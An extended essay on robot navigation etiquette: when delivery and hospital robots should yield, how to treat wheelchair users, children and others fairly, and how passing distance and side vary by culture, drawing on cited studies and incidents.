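Knight and colleagues tested whether people would step aside for a robotic chair that paused, swivelled from side to side or rolled forwards and backwards. On people's first encounter with the chair, only rolling worked, in 44 per cent of trials. On the second and third encounters, rolling worked in just 0 and 10 per cent of trials, while swivelling worked in 44 and 60 per cent. Each percentage comes from only about nine people, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: people first needed a blunt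 signal to understand what the chair was doing there, and once they knew, they resented being pressed to move.

### Showing that the robot is yielding

Yielding doesn't help if the person doesn't notice it. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, showed 102 people online videos of a robot meeting them at a doorway both needed to enter. The robot used a different cue in each video: it stopped abruptly, slowed over the last metre, stopped and reversed by 10 centimetres, turned away from the door, or turned twice towards the door as if waving the person in. After each video, participants said who should go first.

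Participants rated the small retreat as the most trustworthy and the easiest to understand, and 85 per cent read it correctly. It clearly beat the abrupt stop on every measure, but its lead over the waving movement could have been due to chance. The plain stop and the wave were read correctly least often, both at 75 per cent. In the case of the plain stop, one person in four thought a robot standing still at the door was about to go through it.

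Those percentages may overstate how well participants understood all five cues. Every cue meant "you first", so a participant who assumed that robots give way would have got every answer right. The study can't show whether people could tell a yielding robot from one about to go first, which they would need to do if robots took turns with people.

A retreat of 10 centimetres also makes hardly any room. Zhou (2025), in *Perceived Appropriateness*, asked people how a robot should correct itself after behaving badly in a narrow space, and they strongly preferred it to move aside and stop, whatever it had done wrong. These findings are compatible if the retreat works as a signal and moving aside makes room. A robot at a doorway could back up slightly as soon as it detects someone coming, then move completely out of the way.

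In a corridor, a robot may be able to make room without stopping. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020) first studied how people pass each other in a laboratory. They asked pairs of colleagues to pass repeatedly in the narrow aisles of a mock shop, one playing the clerk and the other a customer, and recorded 54 crossings. People nearly always stepped to one side, kept walking and turned their shoulders just before they met. The clerk usually turned first, and in six crossings the customer stood and waited for the clerk to make way. People evidently settled who should yield partly by role, without needing to work out who had arrived first.

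Senft and colleagues then gave the clerk's part to a robot 54 centimetres wide. It moved towards the wall when a person came within four metres, and turned its body 60 degrees about 1.8 seconds before they met. The 23 participants preferred the robot when it turned. Most delivery and cleaning robots can't do this because their wheels can't drive in one direction while the body faces another.

### What happens on real streets

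Outside the laboratory, people seem to give way far more readily. Cheon and Shin call the pattern in Seoul "robot privilege", a tacit expectation that people will yield to robots and not the other way round. They did more than 120 hours of fieldwork, including interviews with shop staff and people who work on the street. A man handing out leaflets said, "That thing only goes straight. People go around." A van driver told them that he moves his cart aside at lunchtime, when two robots come past together.

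Pelikan and colleagues saw much the same in England, where they filmed about 12 hours of video around Starship's knee-high robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton. They also spent a week observing in Tallinn. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a post, twisted sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker taking a delivery pulled a trolley in and waited until the robot had passed before placing a traffic cone. Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work" and warn that it does not imply acceptance.

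The airport clips that Brown and colleagues chose, from 40 episodes they found noteworthy, likewise show people making way for cleaning robots.

These three studies show that people in several countries often make way for different machines, and how they do it. None of the studies counted encounters, so we don't know how often the person moved first. They also don't show whether the robots would have yielded if the person had kept going. In Seoul, human operators carrying controllers discreetly followed the robots and sometimes adjusted their speed or route, so when a robot seemed not to yield, the decision may sometimes have been an operator's.

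Laboratory participants and pedestrians faced different situations, so their behaviour doesn't show that one group is more stubborn than the other. Stepping round a robot on a pavement usually takes a second or less, while letting one take the lift means waiting half a minute. In Thomas's doorway study, the robot gave way if people kept walking, and they had several trials in which to learn this. A pedestrian in Seoul who hears a horn can't be sure the robot will do the same. Zhou, who also observed people and a robot in the field, found that the width of the path, the robot's behaviour and the kind of person all affected whether people yielded. A single figure for how often people give way to robots would therefore not mean much.

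A robot that never yields can avoid complaints because each person it delays loses so little time. But if 20 robots each delay 100 people an hour by one second, those people together lose more than half an hour every hour. The burden is also uneven, since stepping aside is easy for an office worker and may be impossible for someone using a mobility aid.

Cheon and Shin want designers to replace commands such as the horn with movements that invite both the robot and the person to adjust. They don't conclude that robots should always defer. People adjust to one another in much the same way, but a robot doing this must be able to tell when someone has adjusted, and the window cleaner's robot apparently couldn't.

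### The robot with an emergency drug

Urgency can change who should go first at a doorway. If a hospital robot is carrying a drug to a patient who may die without it, delaying the robot by a second may matter more than delaying a visitor by a minute. Almost anyone would agree to wait if they knew. The difficulty is deciding who may declare the trip urgent and how to inform the visitor.

The clinician who orders the drug or the pharmacist who releases it should make the declaration, because they know what the patient needs. They should have to make a new one for each trip, and it should lapse when the robot hands the drug over. The company that runs the robots should not have this power, because it can find a reason to call nearly any delivery urgent. In the lift experiment, for example, the robot announced that it "urgently" had to deliver a meal.

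A visitor in the corridor can't check whether the emergency is real, so she needs a signal that robots use for nothing else. It should use both sound and light, to reach people who can't hear or can't see, and preferably include a short spoken instruction about where to stand. Ambulance sirens work because drivers rarely hear one without cause. If a hospital used its emergency signal for routine linen deliveries, people would soon ignore it. Logging every emergency declaration and having someone outside the pharmacy review the log would help prevent that.

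It is less certain that people would respond to the signal. Babel and colleagues chose a food delivery partly because they thought nearly everyone would give way in an emergency, leaving little to measure. But they also cite earlier research in which people were reluctant to help robots even when the robot's task was more urgent. A hospital should test its signal on its own visitors before relying on it.

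Even in an emergency, a robot shouldn't push past people. The person in its way may be deaf or unable to move quickly, or may be a nurse running to the same patient. But urgency can reasonably change who goes first when both could stop. The robot can signal from further off and enter a doorway ahead of someone who is still several metres away.

The robot probably loses little time in such encounters. By Thomas's figures, each contested doorway delays it by about five seconds, while missing the lift in Babel and colleagues' scenario delays it by 30. A hospital would therefore gain more by letting the robot reserve a lift and hold doors open in advance, neither of which requires passers-by to recognise an emergency. If a drug can't wait, a member of staff can run with it, take the stairs and shout for people to move.

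### A default for designers

A designer can reasonably start with a robot that yields but takes its turn as soon as someone offers one. Before a doorway or a narrow stretch, it should wait to one side of the opening and back up slightly to show that it is waiting. When the other person stops or stands back, it should go through promptly. If nobody offers a turn within a set time, it can ask once, politely. If that fails, it should take another route or call staff. It shouldn't ask the same people again, since people quickly tired of the chair that rolled at them, and it shouldn't advance on anyone who hasn't moved.

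The evidence for this default is limited. The experiments with real robots involved a few dozen people, many of them students, and the larger samples watched videos. A trial in a working building could overturn the default if the same robots switched at random between always yielding and taking turns. Researchers would have to record delays to people and robots separately, log every contact and near miss, and ask people who gave way whether they had felt forced. The trial would need to be much bigger than the doorway studies, with about 175 encounters under each rule, each with a different person, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in deference from 51 to 65 per cent. Thomas had at most 60 encounters for each version of his robot, from 20 people.

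Turn-taking would be the better default indoors if it saved passers-by time, perhaps because the robots cleared the corridor sooner, and if near misses did not increase and few people felt bullied. If it saved only the robots time, the case for it would depend on what they were carrying.

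## When a robot may treat some people differently

A robot that yields by default still has to choose between people when it can't get out of everyone's way. Suppose a delivery robot has to pull over so that people can get through the gap beside a parked bicycle. If it goes left, it will block a man with a suitcase, and if it goes right, it will block a woman leaning on a walker.

Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, accept that a robot may treat people differently for a fair reason, but not in a way that reproduces discrimination. For example, a robot may move at a different speed around older adults than around young people, because the two groups differ physically. It would have no such reason to change speed according to race.

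A workable definition of a fair reason for treating someone differently is that it must concern the burden the encounter places on the person, such as the room she needs, the effort of changing course or the danger if something goes wrong. Age is only indirectly related to that burden, since many people of 75 walk faster than a delivery robot.

Treating people differently can also be unfair even when it looks polite. Hurtado and colleagues examined an earlier model that sets a private zone around each person, which the robot must not enter, and how near the robot may come to interact. Gender is one of the inputs, coded as 0 for men and 1 for women, and the model never allows the robot to use the nearer interaction zone with women. People's reactions can change only a different input, how familiar the person is, so no amount of feedback from women would bring the robot closer. The extra distance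 might do a woman no harm on a pavement, but it would mean worse service from a guide robot.

### What should be equal

A designer who wants a robot to treat everyone the same has to decide what to hold equal, such as the gap it leaves, the time it waits or how often it yields. The UK Department for Transport's *Inclusive Mobility*, a guide to designing accessible streets, describes indirect discrimination as rules that apply to everyone but put people with a protected characteristic, such as age or disability, at an unfair disadvantage. A robot that keeps a doorway clear for five seconds and then drives in could fit that description, because five seconds may be too short for someone with a walking frame to get through.

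*Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, 2020) sets out several definitions of fairness from Brandão's earlier work with colleagues and applies them to a simulated drone searching Oxford for disaster victims. The drone's base was in the city centre, where many students live, so a thorough search nearby found mostly young people. Disaster responders, however, often give priority to children and older adults. The definitions also apply to yielding, although Brandão did not study it.

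| Definition | For the rescue drone | For a robot that yields |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The chance of finding a person does not depend on her group | The chance of yielding to a person does not depend on her group |
| Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls | Do as well as possible for the group it is least likely to find | Do as well as possible for the group that bears the most |
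| Affirmative action | Find people from different groups in a chosen ratio | Yield to different groups in a chosen ratio |

A robot that yields equally often to everyone can still delay some people much more than others. Suppose a robot yields in 80 of every 100 encounters with people on foot and 80 of every 100 with wheelchair users, which satisfies demographic parity. When it fails to yield, a person on foot steps round it and loses one second, while a wheelchair user has to back up and loses 20. Averaged over all encounters, people on foot lose 0.2 seconds and wheelchair users lose 4. To bring the wheelchair users' average down to 0.2 seconds, the robot would have to yield to them in 99 of every 100 encounters.

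The robot could also equalise the averages by obstructing people on foot until they too lost four seconds, which would help nobody. Brandão similarly found that a drone aiming for equal numbers of men and women could serve both groups worse than under demographic parity. Rawlsian fairness rules this out, because making other people worse off does nothing for the worst-off.

The usual objection to the Rawlsian definition is that it can let a tiny gain for one group outweigh a large loss for everyone else. The drone faced this kind of trade-off because older people lived further out and more scattered, so finding a fairer mix of ages meant finding fewer people in total. A robot that yields mostly delays itself, so giving way to a wheelchair user usually takes nothing from anyone on foot.

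### Arrival, need, urgency and courtesy

To apply first come, first served, a robot needs to know only when each person arrived. People already accept this rule in queues, and it settles ties well. But it disadvantages slow walkers, who lose their turn to anyone able to hurry. It also ignores what happens to whoever comes second. If a robot has taken the last space in a hospital lift, a wheelchair user can't take the stairs instead, as a visitor on foot could.

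Priority by need works better for the lift, because it depends on what each person would have to do if the robot did not yield. Brandão notes that disaster responders similarly attend first to the people most at risk. On a pavement, a person on foot can usually turn sideways or step off the kerb, but a wheelchair user can do neither. Need also depends on the place, so the same wheelchair user may need no priority where the pavement is four metres wide.

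Some people who don't use wheelchairs also have such needs. In London research cited by the Department for Transport, 9 per cent of people with impairments could stand for less than a minute without discomfort, and another 24 per cent for no more than five minutes. They may find it harder to stand and wait for a robot to clear a doorway than to walk round the robot.

A robot can briefly put urgency ahead of need if it has good evidence that the situation is urgent. Hurtado and colleagues give the example of a care robot that obstructs hospital staff responding to an emergency. In September 2025, someone filmed a Serve Robotics delivery robot blocking a fire truck on an active call in Hollywood, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*. A robot can easily detect sirens and flashing lights, but it can't tell a nurse running to a patient from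 one running for a bus. It should clear the way for sirens, alarms and moving stretchers, and not guess why anyone else is hurrying.

Courtesy to age or status is the weakest of these principles. When age matters because of slowness or poor balance, the principle of need already covers it. A fit 70-year-old loses nothing if the robot treats her like anyone else, and she may take offence if it doesn't. Status has even less to do with the encounter. A hospital could program its robots to yield sooner to consultants than to porters, or a delivery company could favour its subscribers, but neither could show that meeting a robot inconveniences those people more than others. A robot can make way for every visitor without ranking them, as the clerk does in Senft and colleagues' shop-aisle example.

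### The same gap on a narrow pavement

The Department for Transport recommends pavements at least 2 metres wide. Where that isn't feasible, it treats 1.5 metres as the minimum in most places, so that a wheelchair user and a person on foot can pass each other. On a 1.5-metre pavement, a robot 0.6 metres wide, slightly wider than the ones in Seoul, leaves 0.9 metres if it stays up against the wall. A wheelchair 0.7 metres wide then has 0.2 metres to spare, and a person on foot who is 0.5 metres across has 0.4.

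The wheelchair in this example is wide. In the 1999 survey that the Department uses, the average width was 0.63 metres, and about 95 per cent of wheelchairs were no wider than 0.7 metres. Transport Scotland's *Summary of "the accessible public realm"* reports that a 2020 review found no compelling evidence for changing the guide's widths. But these figures leave out the user's hands and elbows. Someone pushing their own wheels needs at least 5 centimetres on each side, and preferably 10, which takes up half or all of the spare 20 centimetres.

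The guide's figures for other people allow for movement as well as body width, and several of them need more than the robot leaves.

| Person passing the robot | Width needed | Left over from 0.9 m |
|---|---|---|
| On foot, no walking aid | Under 0.7 m | More than 0.2 m |
| With one stick | 0.75 m | 0.15 m |
| With two sticks, crutches or a walking frame | 0.9 m | Nothing |
| In a 0.7 m manual wheelchair, with 0.1 m each side for hands | 0.9 m | Nothing |
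| With a long cane or an assistance dog | 1.1 m | 0.2 m too little |
| Blind person with a human guide | 1.2 m | 0.3 m too little |

Suppose a designer sets a robot 0.6 metres wide to keep 0.2 metres from everyone it passes on a pavement 1.5 metres wide. A person on foot who takes up 0.5 metres has another 0.2 metres between her and the kerb. A wheelchair 0.7 metres wide leaves no space, so its outer wheel runs along the edge. If the robot swerves slightly, the person on foot can turn her shoulders or step into the road, but the wheelchair can't move sideways and may tip if a wheel drops off the kerb. The robot would record the same clearance for both.

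Stopping beside a wheelchair user on a narrow stretch of pavement doesn't help, because a stationary robot is still 0.6 metres wide. She may not be able to turn back. A skilled user of a manual wheelchair can turn round in a space 1.5 metres square, but not with a robot standing in it, and larger outdoor electric chairs have a turning circle of 2.42 metres. The robot therefore has to wait in a wide part of the pavement, or retreat to one, before she enters the narrow stretch.

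Fixed obstacles leave even less room. OPENspace's *Widths of footways and footpaths* notes that badly placed permanent features have significantly narrowed many pavements. The Department accepts a width of 1 metre beside an obstacle such as a lamp post, for up to 6 metres, and the robot and the wheelchair cannot pass each other there. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot takes 7.5 seconds to travel 6 metres. A wheelchair user moving at 1 metre per second covers 7.5 metres in that time. Before entering, the robot has to check that nobody is in the passage or within 7.5 metres of the far end, so it must see at least 13.5 metres ahead. If it can't, it must be able to reverse out.

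### Pittsburgh and West Hollywood

Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student, was the wheelchair user whom a Starship robot trapped in the street during the Pittsburgh trial. On 21 October 2019, she was crossing Forbes Avenue when she came to the robot sitting motionless on the kerb ramp. In her account, excerpted by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ), the robot stayed there as the walk signal ended, and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. A person on foot could have stepped up beside the robot, but she forced her chair up the kerb next to the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

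Starship blamed a mapping error at that junction and said its robots were meant to wait behind the ramp, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). That may explain Ackerman's encounter, but other wheelchair users had trouble too. Heather Tomko told the newspaper that earlier the same day, a robot in the middle of the pavement had left her no room to pass. Government Technology's *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland Pa Sidewalks* reports that Alisa Grishman once got stuck behind a robot on a kerb ramp for three traffic-light cycles.

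Starship had already tested its robots with disability organisations and described the tests as positive and thorough. The trial was paused within two hours of Ackerman's complaint. Testing resumed after Starship changed the software, and the service opened the following January, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

A robot that never waited on a ramp would have left Ackerman's way clear even if it had not detected her. Brandão makes the related point that a planner for rescue drones can treat places fairly even when it has no data about the people in them.

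The collision in West Hollywood had a different cause. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was filming a Serve robot that kept swerving into the path of his mobility scooter. As he accelerated to get round it, the robot stopped and he ran into it. Serve said its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which Serve considers its fail-safe state.

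If Serve is right, the robot got in Chaney's way because of software meant to let him pass. Each time he changed course, the software may have predicted a new path for him and steered the robot into it, much as two pedestrians dodge to the same side. A robot that held a steady course would have been easier for him to pass. The sudden stop was also a problem because a scooter moving at 4 miles per hour travels about 1.8 metres in the second its rider may need to react. In its published statement, Serve called Chaney a pedestrian and did not say whether the software had recognised his scooter.

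Both complaints drew abuse. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that people accused Ackerman of whining because no car had hit her. Commenters accused Chaney of staging the collision, and he received death threats. Other people who have trouble with a robot may not complain, so complaints probably undercount these incidents.

### What disabled people and older adults ask for

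Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities by video, 12 of them wheelchair users. Participants responded to footage and pictures of delivery robots, so their answers mostly describe what they expected to happen. All 15 worried about losing pavement space to robots that failed to make way. Ten described what they might have to do, such as backing up until they could leave the pavement, or going onto grass, where one said his wheelchair could sink. Fourteen reacted negatively to a picture of several robots together.

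Three participants pointed out that a robot stopping to let them pass might stop in their wheelchair's path. They would then have to change direction to get past it, which takes effort and careful manoeuvring, especially in a manual chair. Nine doubted that a robot could steer properly around someone whose mobility aid moves differently from a person on foot. Some wanted the robot to show that it had noticed their wheelchair or their slower pace.

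The participants were not against robots in general, and four in five were interested in using delivery robots themselves. Han and colleagues also ran four workshops that each paired a disabled person with a roboticist. In one, a wheelchair user who wanted a robot to fetch her groceries learned that it would be slower than a human helper. She said it could take three times as long, because she disliked inconveniencing others more than waiting. A planner that measures a person's burden only by delay would not account for that preference.

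The researchers also interviewed eight robotics practitioners. One engineer said that her company did high-impact, low-effort tasks first, and that accessibility can get lower priority when impact means the number of people affected. A Rawlsian designer would instead start with the few people for whom the robot causes the most trouble.

Blind people may not know where a robot has stopped or which way it is facing. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, describes meeting a robot while out with her guide dog. She hoped it would detect her and roll away, but it stayed put, and her dog sat down. The robot may have stood still to yield to her while she waited for it to leave.

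A guide robot travels with a blind person and may claim priority on her behalf. In *Beyond Omakase*, Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 blind people in Japan about moving through crowds. They then watched 13 blind people, three of whom they had interviewed, walk through a busy museum with a suitcase-shaped robot. All 13 wanted information about their surroundings and wanted to be able to intervene. Ten preferred to take the lead themselves in asking bystanders to move.

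One participant thought the robot should give warnings only in urgent situations, saying, "I don't feel I have the right to assert myself that much." Another said she would be less embarrassed by the robot making the announcement than by having to call out herself. A guide robot should therefore let its user choose whether it asks people to make way.

Much less is known about what older adults want. The oldest person Han and colleagues interviewed was 52. Kamikubo and colleagues interviewed people aged up to 75, but asked about getting around without sight, not about ageing. In one of Han and colleagues' workshops, a 26-year-old researcher worried that a robot that changed height might terrify older people, but she was only guessing. Slowing down near older adults is a reasonable precaution, but these studies don't show that older adults have asked for it.

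According to Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026), the company's robots now become more cautious and get extra human oversight when they see a wheelchair or other mobility device. If a robot meets someone using one on a narrow path, it announces that a human operator is taking over and then reverses out of the way. The company says it is still working on recognising canes so that its robots can announce themselves to cane users.

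Starship gives no figures for how often its robots recognise a wheelchair or how long an operator takes to respond. Reversing is the right response once a robot and a wheelchair user have met, but a robot that had waited at the wide end would not need an operator's help. Starship also reports that guide dogs treat its robots like street furniture. Girma's dog was just as calm, but that didn't settle whether Girma or the robot should move.

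### Robots that avoid children

Japanese researchers have built a robot that treats people differently depending on how old they appear. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes their work, presented in 2015, with the robot, Robovie 2, in an Osaka shopping complex. When someone blocked its path, the robot politely asked them to step aside and, if they didn't, went the other way. Groups of unsupervised children deliberately blocked it, and some hit, kicked or insulted it.

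The researchers then modelled the risk of abuse using the length of the interaction, the number of people nearby and whether those people were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the estimated risk was high, the robot headed for a taller person or a more crowded area, where an adult might intervene. As a result, it was abused less in the mall.

Moving away from children does them little harm if the robot is only passing through, because they then have the corridor to themselves. The researchers were also responding to abuse they had observed, not to a stereotype. But the system cannot always tell a well-behaved child from a troublesome one. If the robot gives directions or helps lost visitors, children lose that help when it moves away from them. The robot also relies on nearby adults to protect it, though they haven't agreed to do so.

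Height is a poor guide to age, too. In the survey that the Department for Transport uses, the average seated height of wheelchair users was 1.24 metres, and 95 per cent were no taller than 1.37 metres. A robot with the Osaka threshold would class nearly all of them as children, and might drive away from a wheelchair user who wanted its help. It would presumably have classed Carolyn Marvin as an adult who was safe to approach, even though police arrested her at 78 for blocking a robot in Philadelphia.

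The robot could instead respond to the blocking, and leave if someone of any height steps in front of it three times in a minute. It would then react later than the Osaka robot and might be kicked a few more times. That seems acceptable, because the robot's owner can pay for repairs, and children who have done nothing wrong keep the same service as everyone else.

Safety is a better reason to treat children differently. A guide-dog user in Kamikubo and colleagues' study said her mindset changes around children because they are low down and can move unpredictably. A robot that slows near anyone under 1.4 metres will also slow near wheelchair users, but this mistake does them little harm.

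### Appearance or movement

A designer who gives priority by need must decide how the robot will recognise that need. The robot could infer age or disability from a person's appearance, but detectors make errors, and even a perfect one would miss needs that aren't visible. The Department for Transport includes heart and breathing conditions among the disabilities that can affect mobility, and says that people with walking difficulties outnumber wheelchair users by about ten to one. Visible signs can also change. Chaney uses crutches for short distances and a scooter for longer ones, so a robot could classify him in two different ways on the same day.

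Classifying passers-by also means collecting information about their health without their agreement. Brandão lists loss of privacy among the drawbacks of fairness rules based on personal characteristics. Under Starship's extra oversight, a stranger presumably starts watching through the robot's cameras when a wheelchair appears. A spoken announcement that an operator is taking over may also draw attention to the wheelchair user. Some of Han and colleagues' participants wanted recognition, but a robot can show it has noticed someone by moving over early, without announcing why.

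Alternatively, the robot can respond to measurements of how wide a person and their equipment are, how fast they are moving and how much room there is on each side. It would then treat a wheelchair, a double pushchair and a courier's trolley alike if they need the same width. The robot wouldn't have to guess anyone's age or health, but it would miss needs that don't show in movement, such as those of someone who can't hear the robot or who finds standing painful.

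If a robot treats everyone with the most caution, it doesn't need to tell people apart. On the 1.5-metre pavement, it would have to leave everyone the 1.2 metres that a blind person with a guide needs. A robot 0.6 metres wide could then never pass anyone, and would have to wait for the whole narrow stretch to clear. As at a busy doorway, the waits become impractical as foot traffic increases. For a stretch 6 metres long, they average at least 3.7 seconds with six people a minute and at least 75 seconds with 30.

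A more serious problem is that no single behaviour is the most cautious for everyone. A full stop may reassure a person on foot, but stationary robots obstructed Chaney's scooter and left Ackerman in the road. A spoken warning can help a blind person who hears well but may be useless to Girma.

Combining these approaches would work better. Rules about places should protect everyone, so the robot should stay off kerb ramps except to cross, and enter a narrow stretch only when the far end is clear. Elsewhere, it should respond to width, speed and available room. If it recognises a wheelchair, cane or guide dog, it can give the person more space or time, or make a sound, but it should still yield as usual to someone whose aid it fails to recognise. It doesn't need to estimate anyone's gender or race, or an adult's age.

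At the parked bicycle, the robot should pull over on the side of the man with the suitcase, because the woman with the walker needs about 0.9 metres and moves slowly, while he can probably step around it. But he may have a heart condition that no sensor would detect, so people need a way to correct the robot. Several of Han and colleagues' participants wanted a button or a spoken command that would make the robot leave the pavement. Anyone should be able to use this without giving a reason, even if some people do it for fun.

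The button would also have to be within reach. The Department for Transport recommends placing controls for wheelchair users between 0.75 and 1.2 metres above the ground. The Starship robots in Pittsburgh were about 0.6 metres tall, and Tomko said they were too low for her to use. A button on the lid would be out of reach for some of the people most likely to need it, so it would be better on a rigid post.

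## Adjusting distance and passing side to local custom

A company that sells the same delivery robot in Seoul, Milton Keynes and Philadelphia has to decide which settings to change for each city. Pedestrians in different countries tend to pass on different sides, and they say they prefer different distances. It is much less certain whether they also differ in how they queue, look at one another or make way for older people.

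### Preferred distance

The largest comparison of preferred distances, *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017), surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries about distance in conversation rather than while walking. Each participant saw two human-like figures at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them.

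The average distance people preferred to keep from strangers ranged from under 90 centimetres in Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria to over 120 in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia. The Saudi result is the opposite of what Hall's theory predicts, because he grouped Arab countries with Latin America and southern Europe as "contact cultures", where people stand close and touch more. The Romanian average comes from only 56 people, 48 of them women. With people they knew well, though, Romanians preferred some of the shortest distances, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017).

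Designers shouldn't copy the 135.1 centimetres that the paper gives as the overall average for strangers, because it is probably not an average of the distances people marked. The same number appears in the paper's statistical model as the intercept, which is the distance the model predicts when temperature, age and all the other predictors are zero.

The model's other effects are small. People wanted strangers about 0.8 centimetres closer for each extra degree of average local temperature, and women wanted them 3.7 centimetres further away than men did. Preferences can also shift over time. Preferred distances rose by about half during the COVID-19 pandemic, after Sorokowska and colleagues had collected their data in 2013.

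Walking experiments measure behaviour instead of preferences, but the published cross-cultural comparisons mostly cover people walking in single file. Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, found that crowding slowed Indian walkers less than German ones. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) added French data and estimated that walkers would be 45 centimetres apart in France, 37 in Germany and 22 in India when the line came to a standstill. The paper nevertheless calls the cultural differences weak, because speed rose linearly with the space ahead in all three countries.

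### Passing side

Two people walking towards each other pass easily only if both move to their own right or both to their own left. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) had 40 young adults walk along a corridor in Bordeaux. Participants slightly preferred to move to their right to pass someone standing still, and this preference was clearly stronger when the other person was walking towards them. The team also tracked 2,670 people in a shopping street, where those walking in opposite directions separated into lanes but spread almost evenly across the street when few people were about.

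Moussaïd and colleagues explain the preference for passing on one side as a convention. Either side would work, but once most people in a place favour one, everyone else does better by joining them. Different regions can therefore settle on different sides. Moussaïd and colleagues note that pedestrians in Japan prefer the left.

*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of robot and pedestrian recordings from five countries, lists the United States, Spain and Germany as places where people walk on the right, and Singapore, Japan and India as places where they walk on the left. It presents this as common knowledge, not as a finding. The walking side matches the driving side in all six countries, and *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) describes that match as a well-known norm. But Moussaïd and colleagues point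 to parts of Britain where pedestrians keep right although cars keep left. The driving side is therefore a sensible first guess, but someone should check it on site.

Even where a convention exists, many people don't follow it. For *Go left or right?* (2019), participants stood around a circle and crossed to the opposite point, and 69 per cent of the paths curved to the right. One participant went left every time, but the split was not simply between people who always go right and people who always go left. *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019) reports that in Japan, between 17 and 20 of 32 walkers went left around a box in a corridor. Even if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would occur about one time in five.

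If people go right 69 per cent of the time and ignore the robot, a robot that always keeps right will choose the wrong side in nearly one encounter in three. Two such people would choose compatible sides only 57 per cent of the time if neither reacted to the other. Pedestrians do much better because they watch each other and adjust, so a robot needs to do the same.

### Touch, gaze, queues and elders

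*Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) compared how pedestrians get past one another in the United States and Israel. Local research assistants, rather than robots, walked towards pedestrians in an American campus hallway and on an enclosed stretch of pavement at an Israeli university, then stepped left or right about a metre before they met. The assistant and the pedestrian gently bumped into each other in about 3 of 145 encounters in the United States and 38 of 100 in Israel.

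Xiao and colleagues conclude that Israelis are less averse to contact. That is plausible, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the Israeli pavement may also have been narrower or busier than the American hallway. The paper doesn't give widths or crowd densities, and one campus isn't enough to represent a country.

Some of the other Israeli figures are unreliable. The paper's table breaks down the same 100 encounters twice, by where the assistant looked and by which way the assistant stepped. The percentages by gaze work out to 13 minor conflicts, such as brushing past, but those by side work out to 45. Both breakdowns give 38 bumps.

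In the United States, 46 per cent of encounters led to some conflict when the assistant stepped left, and 31 per cent did when the assistant stepped right. Xiao and colleagues call this difference significant, though a simple test on their percentages gives p = 0.08. In Israel, the side made little difference.

The assistants also sometimes looked the opposite way from where they were going. This raised the share of encounters with a conflict from 25 to 48 per cent in the United States, and the share with a bump from 23 to 54 per cent in Israel. Misleading gaze caused problems in both countries, so the study gives no reason to vary a robot's gaze signals by country.

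There is less evidence on queueing. The single-file experiments suggest that people may stand closer together in some countries, which could matter for a robot that mistakes a gap in a queue for a way through. They don't show whether people in those countries mind more or less when something cuts through the line. Marpally and colleagues have labelled 328 recorded segments in which a robot crosses a queue, which researchers could use to begin comparing reactions.

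The distance survey offers only weak, indirect evidence about deference to elders. Older people wanted slightly more distance from acquaintances, by 0.08 centimetres per year of age, or 4 centimetres over 50 years, but a designer can't infer from this who goes first through a door in any country.

### What happens when people meet robots

In *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots*, Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) used real humanoid robots 56 centimetres tall. Twelve Arab and 12 German participants placed one robot beside another and then joined them for an imaginary conversation. The Arab participants stood an average of 65.8 centimetres from the robots, and the German participants 85.6 centimetres. Both groups placed the robots about the same distance apart.

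The difference between Arab and German participants faded when the robots moved. In a second experiment with mostly the same people, the robots walked up to each participant and stopped at 65 centimetres in one condition and 85 in the other. Each group split evenly between the two distances. Half of all participants hadn't noticed that the distance changed, and some found the robots' gibberish speech and wandering gaze more disturbing than the distance. Among those who did notice, five of six Arabs and four of seven Germans preferred the distance typical of their own group, but that is too few people to show much.

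Negative attitudes to robots predicted preferred stopping distance better than culture did. On a questionnaire about these attitudes, people who preferred the nearer stop averaged 2.75 and those who preferred the farther one averaged 3.68, while the Arab and German averages were nearly identical. Eresha and colleagues conclude that personal factors strongly affect preferred distance regardless of cultural convention.

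*Cultural differences in how an engagement seeking robot should approach* (Joosse and colleagues, 2014) reports an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Participants judged how a robot should approach a group of people, but did not meet a robot themselves. They generally wanted it to stay out of the intimate zone, but Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did. Hall had classed Asian populations as keeping their distance, so this result, like the Saudi average, is a reason not to set a robot's distance by his regional classifications.

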